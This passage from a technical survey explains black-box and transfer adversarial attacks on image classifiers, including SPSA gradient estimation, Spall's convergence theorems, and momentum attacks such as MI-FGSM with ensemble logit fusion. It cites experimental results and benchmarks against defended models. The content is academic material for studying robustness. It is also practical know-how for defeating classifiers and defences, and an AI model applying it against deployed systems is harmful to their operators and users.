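Suppose the attacker averages n independent ±1 directions on a linear function:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ (g·vₖ)vₖ

Each vₖ has squared length D, and (g·vₖ)² has mean ‖g‖², so the expected squared length of one estimate is D‖g‖². In the three-variable example, the estimates have squared lengths 12, 108, 0 and 48. Their mean is 42, three times the true gradient's squared length of 14.

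Squaring the average of n estimates gives n terms of size D‖g‖² and n(n − 1) cross terms. Two independent estimates each have mean g, so each cross term averages ‖g‖². Dividing the total by n² gives

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² · [1 + (D − 1)/n]

The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g measures how well they line up: one means the same direction and zero means perpendicular. Since g·ĝ averages ‖g‖², the cosine is roughly

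√(n / (n + D − 1))

| Directions n | Evaluations | Cosine, D = 3,072 | Cosine, D = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 256 | 512 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

On a linear function, a step with cosine 0.23 makes 23% of the progress of an equally long step along the true gradient.

Gaussian directions are slightly noisier, with D + 1 in place of D − 1. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) proves that no distribution with uncorrelated components of unit variance can go below D − 1 in the limit of small δ. *Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits* (2026) proves that ±1 is the only choice with independent components that reaches this minimum. The difference between Gaussian and ±1 directions is large for three variables but negligible for images. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues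 found SPSA and NES almost equally effective on ImageNet.

#### Comparison with single-value changes

Ma and Huang also show that changing one randomly chosen coordinate at a time, suitably scaled, reaches the same minimum. So changing all coordinates at once gives no more information per query when the function is smooth and noise-free. Going through the coordinates in order can do better. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives a nearly exact gradient in 6,144 evaluations, whereas 8,192 random directions take 16,384 evaluations and give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is only 0.85.

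Simultaneous perturbation gives an attacker an advantage because the L-infinity budget lets every pixel value move at once. Suppose all components of g have the same size and the attacker takes a sign step after a single pair of evaluations. From a single-value test, the attacker learns which way to move one pixel value. With a simultaneous test, the attacker learns whether to move the whole image along v or −v, and the better choice gets slightly more than half the signs right. For D = 150,528, this step raises a linear loss about 310 times as much on average as the single-value step.

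The gap narrows with more queries. After 8,192 pairs, the simultaneous estimate has about 59% of the signs right, and its step achieves 18% of the largest possible rise. The single-value method has determined 8,192 signs exactly, and its step achieves 5%.

#### Why a nearly perpendicular estimate can work

In *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ask why simultaneous-perturbation estimates can be used to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, even though an estimate from one direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. They argue that an estimate's effect on the model's outputs matters more than its angle to the gradient, and that the accuracy of this effect depends on the numbers of directions and outputs, not the number of parameters.

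A linear loss shows the same pattern. A plain step of size α along ĝ changes the loss by α(g·ĝ), which has mean α‖g‖² and a relative standard deviation of at most about √(2/n), regardless of D. With 8,192 directions, that is 1.6%. For a 224-by-224 image, however, the step is 4.4 times as long as one along the true gradient. The extra length is harmless on an unbounded linear function, but it uses up a perturbation budget and can move the image into regions where the loss is no longer approximately linear.

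### The attack loop

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned SPSA into an attack on image classifiers. They minimise a margin loss:

M(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), taking the maximum over all classes j ≠ y

Here z_j is the logit of class j, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. M is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the model misclassifies the image. Logits respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do, which makes M easier to minimise than the usual loss. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute M, because the difference between two classes' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

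The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget ε around the original image x₀.
2. Draw n vectors v₁, …, vₙ with random components of +1 or −1.
3. For each vector, compute ĝₖ = [M(xₜ + δvₖ) − M(xₜ − δvₖ)] / (2δ) · vₖ.
4. Average the n estimates to get ĝ.
5. Take a plain step, x′ = xₜ − αĝ, or pass ĝ to the optimiser Adam.
6. Project x′ back into the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
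7. Return to line 2 until M falls below −5 or the attack has taken 100 steps.

The projection step in the printed algorithm mistakenly minimises the distance from x′ to x₀, which is a fixed number, instead of the distance from x′ to a point within the budget.

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The overall length of the estimate therefore has almost no effect on the step, whereas a plain step needs a smaller α when the estimates are noisy. The running average of the gradient also works like momentum, since it combines random directions from several steps. Spall mentions that similar smoothing of SPSA estimates can reduce noise.

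Uesato and colleagues average many directions because a graphics processor can evaluate them together and because the attack then converged faster. On a linear function with no limit on the perturbation size, averaging makes no difference, because 8,192 plain steps of size α/8,192, one for each direction, end exactly where one averaged step of size α does. On a real network, separate steps let the attacker respond as the gradient changes, but each step is much noisier than an averaged one.

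They used n = 8,192, δ = 0.01 and an Adam learning rate of 0.01, chosen to make the attack reliable rather than to save computation. They do not give the pixel scale for δ and the learning rate, but a scale of 0 to 1 fits best. On a scale of 0 to 255, ten Adam steps would change a pixel value by only about 0.1, yet many of their attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. If the scale is 0 to 1, δ is about 2.55 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is larger than the budget of 2 they used on ImageNet. This is allowed because only the final image has to stay within the budget.

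### Spall's theorems

Spall's theory concerns a search that runs indefinitely:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − aₖĝₖ

The step size aₖ and the probe size cₖ, which plays the role of δ, both shrink as k grows. Spall proved that the search converges to a minimum x* with probability one. Chen, Duncan and Pasik-Duncan (1999), in *A Kiefer–Wolfowitz Algorithm with Randomized Differences*, and Maryak and Chin (2008), in *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, set out conditions from his proof. The main ones are:

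- The function has three continuous derivatives, and the third is bounded.
- The components of v are independent and symmetric about zero, with finite inverse moments.
- Random errors in the two measurements cancel on average and have bounded variance.
- The steps aₖ shrink to zero but their sum is infinite, so the search can travel any distance. The sum of (aₖ/cₖ)² is finite.
- The search stays within bounds and keeps returning to a region from which an exact downhill path would lead to x*.

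The condition on aₖ/cₖ is there because dividing by a smaller probe magnifies measurement error. The steps must shrink fast enough to offset it.

Chen and colleagues called Spall's conditions restrictive and proved convergence under weaker ones. Their version requires that the gradient not change too abruptly near any point, and it resets a search that strays too far. However, it also assumes that the function has a single extremum.

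#### Speed and efficiency

With the best choice of step and probe sizes, the distance from x* typically shrinks like k^(−1/3), compared with k^(−1/2) for methods that measure the gradient directly. Reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100. Gerencsér (1999), in *Convergence Rate of Moments in Stochastic Approximation with Simultaneous Perturbation Gradient Approximation*, proved the same rate for a version with restarts.

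Spall's main efficiency result is that, with his recommended step and probe sizes, SPSA and the method that changes one value at a time need about the same number of steps to reach a given mean squared error. SPSA therefore needs only 1/D as many evaluations in the long run. In a simulated wastewater plant whose neural-network controller had 412 weights, both methods reached similar accuracy after 80 steps, but SPSA used 160 evaluations and the single-value method used 65,920.

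This seems to contradict the earlier result that random directions extract no more information per query. The explanation is that the estimate contains two kinds of error. If each measurement of f has random error with variance s², a single-value pair gives its component an error variance of s²/(2δ²). One simultaneous pair gives every component that same measurement error, plus an error from the other components of g:

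variance of ĝᵢ ≈ s²/(2δ²) + Σ gⱼ², summing over all j ≠ i

Near a minimum, g approaches zero and the second term disappears, so SPSA gets the same accuracy from two evaluations as the single-value method gets from 2D evaluations. Away from the minimum, or when measurements are precise, the second term dominates and the saving in evaluations can shrink or vanish. Spall says that SPSA compares best with other methods when measurements are noisy.

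#### Global minima

The noise in SPSA can also help the search escape a poor local minimum. Maryak and Chin proved that basic SPSA converges in probability to the set of global minima, meaning the chance of being far from that set goes to zero. Their theorem adds several technical conditions, including one on the long-run behaviour of the errors, and does not give the number of steps the search needs.

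### Which conditions fail for neural networks

The attacker chooses the directions, so the condition on them holds. The attacker also projects every step back into the budget, so the search stays within bounds. A deterministic model easily meets the condition on measurement error, and a model that draws fresh randomness for each query can also meet it if f is the average loss.

The loss is not smooth, because ReLU networks have corners and the margin loss adds another wherever the closest rival class changes. Within a region where the network is linear and the rival stays the same, all higher derivatives are zero and the estimate has no bias. However, a simultaneous probe moves far from x. With δ = 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, the trial images for a 224-by-224 picture lie at a distance of 3.9 from x, so there may well be many corners in between.

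The attack also violates the conditions on step and probe sizes. Uesato and colleagues kept δ and the learning rate fixed and stopped after at most 100 steps, so the bias and noise did not necessarily vanish. A network's loss can have many local extrema, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues does not apply. Uesato and colleagues cite an earlier version of Maryak and Chin's global result as motivation, but concede that its assumptions do not hold exactly.

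The efficiency result applies least well here. A deterministic classifier returns nearly exact scores, so s is close to zero. The best point within the budget usually lies on the edge, where the gradient need not be zero because the loss would keep falling if the budget allowed a larger change. The error from the other components therefore remains throughout the attack. Spall points to extensions of SPSA for constrained problems, but the argument about a vanishing gradient does not establish the 1/D saving here.

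### How a finite probe sees past flat and jagged patches

An exact gradient describes a function only in the immediate surroundings of a point, whereas SPSA compares points a finite distance apart. For ±1 directions, the mean of the estimate's ith component is the average slope of f between xᵢ − δ and xᵢ + δ, with every other pixel value shifted at random by +δ or −δ. This holds for any function, smooth or not.

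The staircase function f(x) = ⌊x⌋ rounds x down to a whole number. Its exact gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. At x = 0.5 with δ = 2, the two trials give ⌊2.5⌋ = 2 and ⌊−1.5⌋ = −2, so the estimated slope is 4/4 = 1, the overall slope of the staircase. With δ = 0.1, both trials give 0, so the estimate is 0. Similarly, if a classifier rounds its input to whole pixel values, its exact gradient is zero, but a probe of 2.55 crosses several steps.

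A jagged function can mislead the exact gradient instead of silencing it. The function f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x) rises steadily apart from small ripples, but its derivative is 1 + 10·cos(100x), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. The two-sided difference is

1 + 0.1·cos(100x)·sin(100δ)/δ

With δ = 1, the estimate always lies between 0.9 and 1.1. As δ shrinks to zero, it approaches the misleading derivative. A larger probe therefore gives a worse estimate of the exact gradient but a better indication of the function's overall trend.

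Simultaneous changes can help with flat patches in another way. If a model rounds its scores, changing one pixel value by δ may not change the result. Changing all of them at once typically moves a linear function by δ‖g‖, which is √D times as much as a single change when the components of g are equal in size. For a 224-by-224 image, this factor is 388.

The probe size δ has to match the scale on which a defence distorts the loss. The estimate is still zero if the loss is flat across all the trial points, and it can average away a real adversarial region that is narrower than the probe. An attacker who does not know the scale of the distortion may have to try several values of δ.

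## Controlled experiments on momentum and transfer

Dong and colleagues based their claim that momentum improves transfer on experiments that ran I-FGSM and MI-FGSM with the same perturbation budget and number of gradient computations. They used 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their models classified correctly, so every later mistake was due to the attack. Both attacks took ten steps with ε = 16, and MI-FGSM used μ = 1. Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 had ordinary training. The other three models, two versions of Inception v3 and one of Inception ResNet v2, had ensemble adversarial training.

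With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding momentum raised the iterative attack's success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. Against one of the adversarially trained models, the rate rose only from 7.5% to 15.1%. For each surrogate, the table gives the average success rate on the three other ordinary models and on the three adversarially trained ones.

| Surrogate | Ordinary: FGSM | Ordinary: I-FGSM | Ordinary: MI-FGSM | Adv. trained: FGSM | Adv. trained: I-FGSM | Adv. trained: MI-FGSM |
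|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 26.6% | 19.6% | 44.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| Inception v4 | 28.8% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 28.8% | 27.1% | 60.8% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 30.2% | 23.5% | 49.1% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 18.9% |

MI-FGSM beat both other attacks in all 24 pairings, with 1.8 to 3 times the success rate of I-FGSM. On the surrogates, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both succeeded at least 98.5% of the time, and their rates never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points. Momentum improved transfer without making the attack on the surrogate succeed more often, although rates this close to 100% cannot show which attack reached the higher loss.

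With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The choice of models is a greater limitation, because three of the four surrogates and all three adversarially trained targets belong to the Inception family.

### Varying one setting at a time

Dong and colleagues then raised the decay factor μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Success on the three other ordinary models rose to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell. Above 1, old gradients count for more than new ones. At μ = 2 with ten steps, the first gradient has a weight of 512, while the other nine have a combined weight of 511. The attack then keeps moving in much the same direction as its first step, which makes it close to FGSM. The peak near 1 is a compromise between following only the latest gradient and following mainly the first.

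With a single step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are identical to FGSM. As the number of steps grew to ten, I-FGSM's transfer success gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

Dong and colleagues raised the perturbation budget ε from 1 to 40 and measured success rates on ResNet-152. The rates rose roughly linearly with ε for all three attacks. MI-FGSM's rose fastest, so an attacker using momentum can reach a given success rate with a smaller budget. But I-FGSM and MI-FGSM used a fixed step size of 1, so they took more steps as ε grew, reaching 40 steps at ε = 40. The extra steps hurt I-FGSM's transfer, which may explain part of the widening gap between the two attacks.

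Successive updates also had a higher cosine similarity under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM, but momentum produces some of this similarity automatically. At μ = 1, the accumulated gradients at steps 9 and 10 share nine terms. Even if the individual gradients were random and unrelated, the two sums would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and their sign vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.80. High similarity between updates is therefore not evidence that momentum has led the attack to a region where the gradients themselves are similar.

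### Attacking several surrogates at once

An image that fools several models is more likely to exploit a weakness they share. An attacker can combine surrogate models in different ways. Let surrogate k have weight wₖ, with the weights summing to one, and let pₖ be the probability it assigns to the true class.

- **Loss fusion** averages the losses: Σ wₖ(−log pₖ).
- **Prediction fusion** averages the probabilities first: −log(Σ wₖpₖ).
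- **Logit fusion** averages the logits of each class, converts these averages into probabilities, and computes the loss from the result.

Logit fusion is closely related to loss fusion. Writing pₖ(j) for the probability that surrogate k gives class j,

logit-fusion loss = Σ wₖ(−log pₖ) + log S, where S = Σⱼ Πₖ pₖ(j)^wₖ

S is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all the surrogates give the same probabilities. Maximising the logit-fusion loss therefore favours both a high average loss and agreement between the surrogates.

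Suppose two equally weighted surrogates each give the true class a probability of 0.1. If both give 0.8 to the same wrong class and 0.1 to another, the loss is 2.30 under loss fusion, prediction fusion and logit fusion. If they prefer different wrong classes, the loss is still 2.30 under the first two but drops to 1.90 under logit fusion. An attacker using logit fusion therefore has a reason to push both models toward the same mistake, which may be more likely to fool a third model as well. Dong and colleagues argued more loosely that logits preserve finer detail about each model's output.

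To compare the methods, they built images on three of the ordinary models, weighted equally, and tested the images on the fourth. They again used ten steps and ε = 16.

| Held-out model | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, predictions | MI-FGSM, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
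| ResNet-152 | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Logit fusion was the best method for every held-out model, whether the attack was FGSM, I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Its lead over prediction fusion was 2.6 to 4.6 points with momentum and up to 9.4 points without it.

Adding surrogates and adding momentum had effects of similar size. On Inception v3, I-FGSM with three surrogates succeeded 72.1% of the time, and MI-FGSM with the best single surrogate succeeded 69.8% of the time. Using both raised the success rate to 87.9%. Results were similar on Inception v4 and Inception ResNet v2, while on ResNet-152 momentum helped more. Momentum also takes less computation, because attacking three surrogates requires three gradients per step.

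To test transfer to adversarially trained models, Dong and colleagues held out one such model at a time and attacked the other six models together for 20 steps. Momentum raised the success rate on the held-out model from 18.6% to 37.6% for one Inception v3, from 18.7% to 40.3% for another, and from 9.9% to 23.3% for Inception ResNet v2. These rates are well above those from a single surrogate. However, the six surrogates always included two adversarially trained models, which an attacker might not have. Attacks using momentum and logit fusion won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

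### L2 budgets and targeted attacks

Momentum also helped when Dong and colleagues limited the L2 norm of the perturbation to 16√N, the norm of a perturbation that changes each of the N pixel values by 16. When run on Inception v3, the iterative attack succeeded against Inception v4 in 39.9% of cases without momentum and 67.6% with it. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, the rates were 17.5% and 44.4%.

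However, perturbations under the same L2 limit can still differ in size. Each of the ten steps was one tenth as long as the limit, so an attack reaches the limit only if every step points in the same direction. Ten steps at right angles to one another would reach only 32% of it. Momentum makes the steps' directions more similar, which makes the total perturbation larger.

Targeted attacks gained much less in absolute terms. With six surrogates and ε = 48, three times the usual budget, momentum raised targeted success on Inception v3 from 9.0% to 17.6%. No adversarially trained model predicted the target class more than 0.9% of the time. Even with momentum, making an unseen model predict a particular wrong class is much harder than making it predict any wrong class.

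### Steadier directions

Because steadier updates are a direct result of averaging, the cosine measurements do not show that steadiness causes transfer.

In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, Wang, Yan and Wei (2022) tested the idea by steadying the gradient in another way. At each step, their attack SMI-FGSM makes 12 copies of the current image, adds random padding around each, shrinks them back to the original size, and averages the 12 gradients. It does not use gradients from earlier steps, but a combined attack, SM²I-FGSM, accumulates these averages with ordinary momentum. Both attacks used ten steps and ε = 16.

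| Surrogate → target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | SMI-FGSM | SM²I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 → Inception ResNet v2 | 21.9% | 47.9% | 53.8% | 76.1% |
| Inception v3 → adv. trained Inception ResNet v2 | 5.4% | 18.7% | 20.0% | 48.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 → Inception v3 | 18.1% | 43.6% | 45.5% | 73.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2 → adv. trained Inception ResNet v2 | 4.6% | 18.8% | 16.3% | 49.8% |

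Successive gradients were more similar under SMI-FGSM than under I-FGSM, and most similar under the combined attack, which also transferred best. This fits the stability explanation, but SMI-FGSM also computes 120 gradients per image instead of ten, and it runs the surrogate on shifted versions of the image, so the perturbation has to work in slightly different positions.

Such changes can improve transfer without making gradients more stable. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, which should make successive gradients less alike, if it affects their similarity at all. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 57.1% for DIM, compared with 42.9% for MI-FGSM. Averaging repeated gradients without transforming the image would test stability more cleanly, but an ordinary deterministic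 surrogate would return the same gradient every time.

### Escape from maxima peculiar to the surrogate

Models trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each may have small regions of error that the others lack. Dong and colleagues thought that I-FGSM gets trapped in these regions and that momentum helps it escape.

I-FGSM transfers less well with more steps even though it still fools the surrogate, which supports this. But Dong and colleagues did not track whether individual images entered or left these regions. Transfer could also fall if I-FGSM kept climbing one broad hill in the loss whose upper part exists only on the surrogate.

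Momentum improves transfer even when the best image from each attack run is used. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, ran PGD and the momentum attack for 100 steps with ε = 16 and used leave-one-out validation to pick the best image from each run. Momentum raised the success rate by 2.9 to 20.1 percentage points in all 26 pairings of a surrogate with a different, undefended model. For example, the rate rose from 29.4% to 46.5% when images made on ResNet-34 were tested on Inception v3. If I-FGSM's only problem were that later steps spoil a good image, choosing the best step should have removed most of this gap.

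### Larger perturbations

Momentum may also improve transfer because it produces larger perturbations. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) measured the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the L2 norm divided by √N, in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. With ε = 16, it was about 7 for PGD and 12 for PGD with momentum. PGD changes many pixel values by much less than ε, and changing them more may be enough to fool more models.

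The experiments covered seven optimisers, four surrogates and nine target models, three of them adversarially trained. When every attack stopped at the same surrogate loss, the optimisers that produced larger perturbations generally transferred better. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded a larger L2 norm improved transfer for every optimiser and surrogate. When each attack instead stopped once its RMS change reached 15, almost all the optimisers transferred about equally well.

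The added reward for size is good evidence that larger perturbations can transfer better, because the experiment changed size directly. The test at a fixed RMS change of 15 is weaker evidence about momentum. An RMS of 15 is close to the maximum of 16, so most pixel values must change by nearly the maximum, and the optimisers can differ in little except the signs of the changes. The attacks also used the gradient itself, not its sign, so none was MI-FGSM. In the test at equal surrogate loss, momentum without the sign step did slightly worse than plain gradient steps and produced smaller perturbations.

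Ranking attacks by perturbation size alone would also place FGSM too high. Its perturbations are about as large as the budget allows, but they transferred worse than MI-FGSM's in every pairing of the 2017 experiments.

Dai and colleagues tested this more directly by modifying momentum to make smaller changes. Their method, ST, penalises the largest change to any pixel value. It keeps a correction term that grows with the perturbation and subtracts it from each step before projecting the image back into the budget. They think this leaves fewer pixel values at the limit. They used 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and ε = 16. They also tried versions that penalise the L1 or L2 norm.

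They reported the size of the change as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the change is smaller. The table also gives the RMS change that corresponds to each average PSNR.

| Attack | Average success | PSNR | Approximate RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 | 9.5 |
| PGD with ST | 32.3% | 30.6 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.9 | 11.5 |
| MI-FGSM with L1 penalty | 42.4% | 28.7 | 9.4 |
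| MI-FGSM with ST | 44.2% | 29.5 | 8.6 |

With the L1 penalty, the momentum attack made changes almost the same size as PGD's but kept nearly all of its advantage. With ST, it made smaller changes than PGD and still had a success rate 12 points higher. The penalty itself probably doesn't explain the difference, because adding ST to PGD raised its success rate by only 0.3 points.

The averages cover eight models, including the surrogate. If each attack fooled the surrogate almost every time, success on the seven unseen models was about 22% for PGD and 36% for MI-FGSM with ST. PGD used a step size of 2 instead of 1.6, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Even so, a larger perturbation probably doesn't explain most of the gain from momentum, at least with this surrogate.

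### Flatter maxima

Another explanation is that an image transfers better when the loss around it is flat. Suppose the target's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted slightly to one side. An image at the top of a narrow peak on the surrogate may then fall on a steep slope of the target, while an image on a broad plateau keeps a high loss. Dong and colleagues had already compared transfer to generalisation, a trained model's ability to handle new data, and some researchers also link generalisation to flatness.

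Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two ways to measure flatness within a radius ξ of the adversarial image x*. In terms of the loss J that the attacker maximises, they are:

- **Zeroth-order flatness:** the largest value of J(x*) − J(x′) for any nearby image x′.
- **First-order flatness:** ξ times the largest L2 norm of the gradient at any nearby image x′.

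Lower values mean a flatter region under both definitions. Zhang and colleagues warn that an image can appear to be in a flat region while lying next to a sharp one, which they call deceptive flatness. For example, neither measure detects a steep drop just outside the radius. Their attack combines the two measures to avoid deceptively flat regions.

Several kinds of evidence link flatness to transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reports a very strong correlation between flatness and transfer across attacks. The standard deviation of the loss around the image predicted transfer better than the slope of the loss did. All the images in this comparison fooled their surrogates, so the weaker attacks did not transfer poorly because they had failed on the surrogates. But the attacks also differed in other ways, any of which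 could have affected both flatness and transfer.

Adding one component to an attack gives a closer comparison. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) measured the average flatness around images from MI-FGSM and four other attacks, with and without LI-Boost, an addition meant to make perturbations less sensitive to small local changes. LI-Boost made the surroundings flatter and improved transfer in all five cases. It also changed the local invariance of the perturbation, so flatness may have been a by-product of whatever improved transfer. The comparison also does not show whether momentum itself leads to flatter regions, because it adds LI-Boost to an attack that already uses momentum.

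*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) argues that an attack needs a region where the loss is both flat and high, because the loss can also be flat where it is low. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on an attack's expected failure on unseen models. The bound contains the attack's loss on the surrogates, a penalty for sharpness, and a measure of how much the surrogates differ from the targets. In their experiments, seeking flatness and using more varied surrogates each improved transfer.

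The bound gives a reason to seek flat regions, but it does not show that a flatter image must transfer better. A method can lower the bound without lowering the quantity it limits, and the attacker cannot measure how much the surrogates differ from an unseen target.

### Weaker interactions between pixels

Wang, Ren and colleagues studied how different parts of a perturbation interact. They defined v as the negative of the SPSA attack's margin loss M, so a higher v means a more successful attack. Suppose changing either region a or region b alone raises v by 1, but changing both raises it by 3. The interaction between the two regions is then 1, the extra effect of changing them together.

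With more than two regions, the interaction depends on which others the attacker has changed. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore average over the possible combinations using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. Computing this for every pair would take far too long, but the average over all n regions simplifies to

average interaction = (1/(n − 1)) · average over i of {[v(all) − v(all except i)] − [v(i alone) − v(none)]}

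The measure of cooperation between regions compares what each region adds to the complete perturbation with what it adds to the original image. Wang, Ren and colleagues suspected that strong cooperation reflects details of the surrogate that other models do not share.

To test this, they varied the settings of an attack on ResNets and DenseNets, networks in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They stopped every attack when its perturbation reached the same L2 norm. Perturbations with stronger interactions transferred less well between the two families. Differences in perturbation size cannot explain this correlation, but changing the settings may have altered other properties of the perturbations.

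Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* that perturbations with weak interactions spread their effect more evenly over the plausible wrong classes, which is why interactions might matter. Otherwise, if the surrogate's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog", the attack may concentrate on making the cat look like a dog, and a target whose second choice is "horse" would be less affected.

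They also show that the interactions sum to δᵀHδ when a second-order approximation of the loss is accurate, where δ is the perturbation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the original image. This sum includes each region's interaction with itself and measures how strongly the loss curves along the perturbation. Interactions are therefore related to flatness, although flatness usually describes the loss around the altered image, not the original.

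#### The proof for momentum

Both papers prove that momentum weakens interactions, but for a modified attack that omits the sign and the normalisation. This attack sets the decay factor at step t to (t − 1)/t and weights the new gradient by 1/t, so each step follows the average of all gradients so far.

This modification makes the perturbation smaller, which by itself reduces δᵀHδ. Suppose the gradient is 1 + δ for a single pixel value, and the attack takes two steps with a step size of 0.5. The ordinary attack moves by 0.5 and then 0.75, reaching 1.25. The averaged version moves by 0.5 and then 0.625, reaching 1.125, because its second step averages the current gradient with the earlier, smaller one. Its δᵀHδ is 1.27, compared with 1.56 for the ordinary attack. The same happens along every direction in which the loss curves upward.

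MI-FGSM produces larger perturbations than I-FGSM, and Wang, Ren and colleagues recognised that this would make a direct comparison unfair. They modified MI-FGSM so that both attacks use the same step sizes, but this does not make the perturbations the same size. Their proof therefore does not establish that standard MI-FGSM weakens interactions.

#### Penalising interactions directly

Wang, Ren and colleagues' experiment with a penalty is more persuasive. They divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid and penalised interaction between the cells by subtracting the average interaction, multiplied by a weight, from the loss that the attack maximises. With ε = 16, the penalty raised the success rate from 37.6% to 63.0% for attacks transferred from DenseNet-201 to Inception v4, and from 29.4% to 56.4% for those transferred from ResNet-34 to Inception v3. Success increased with the weight. Under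 an L2 limit, the rate for ResNet-34 to Inception v3 rose from 61.5% to 83.7%.

With three surrogates used together, the penalty raised the attack's success rate on the unseen Inception v3 from 67.6% to 80.6% but lowered it on ResNet-152, one of the surrogates, from 99.9% to 94.1%. This trade-off is expected if the penalty removes patterns that work mainly on the surrogates. The result supports weakening interactions as a way to improve transfer, but leaves open how much of momentum's own effect comes from doing so.

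## Standardised comparisons of momentum attacks

Dong and colleagues chose their own images and networks to measure the gain from momentum, and most later papers also chose their own. Reported success rates can differ even when the attack settings match. With ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1, Dong and colleagues' MI-FGSM images from Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports 44.5% for the same attack between the same two architectures on a different selection of 1,000 ImageNet images. The 4.3-point difference is more than twice the 1.6 points by which AdaMI beat MI-FGSM on Inception v3.

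### Why papers disagree

Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before classifying it, which can damage a perturbation, but many papers skip this step. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, restored each target's default preprocessing and found that average accuracy on adversarial images made with I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Some papers also test images with fractional pixel values, which an attacker could not save in an ordinary image file.

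Two models with the same name can have different weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that the newer ResNet weights in the torchvision library come from training with stronger data augmentation and resist attacks better. Attack names are ambiguous too. Wang, Lin and colleagues use "PI-FGSM" for a momentum attack guided by the previous gradient, while Wang, Ge and colleagues use it for a "patch-wise" attack that spreads any change exceeding the budget to neighbouring pixels.

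The choice of baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Li, Guo and colleagues tested NAA, an attack on the features in a network's middle layers, with ε = 8 and 100 steps. It lowered the target models' average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65% when added to plain I-FGSM. But it slightly weakened a stronger attack that already used momentum and random image transformations, raising accuracy from 42.42% to 42.60%.

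### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues published a comparison of 27 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. They used a ResNet-50 to create adversarial images from 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures, with ε = 16 and, for iterative attacks, ten steps of 1.6. They tested the images on eight ordinary models: the ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers.

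They also tested five defences: an adversarially trained model, the denoiser HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. NRP cleans the image with a trained network, and DiffPure cleans it with a diffusion model, by adding random noise and then removing it.

The published averages include the ResNet-50 surrogate. The other columns below leave it out.

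| Attack | Published average | 12 unseen models | 7 ordinary unseen models | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0% | 35.0% | 37.6% | 31.4% |
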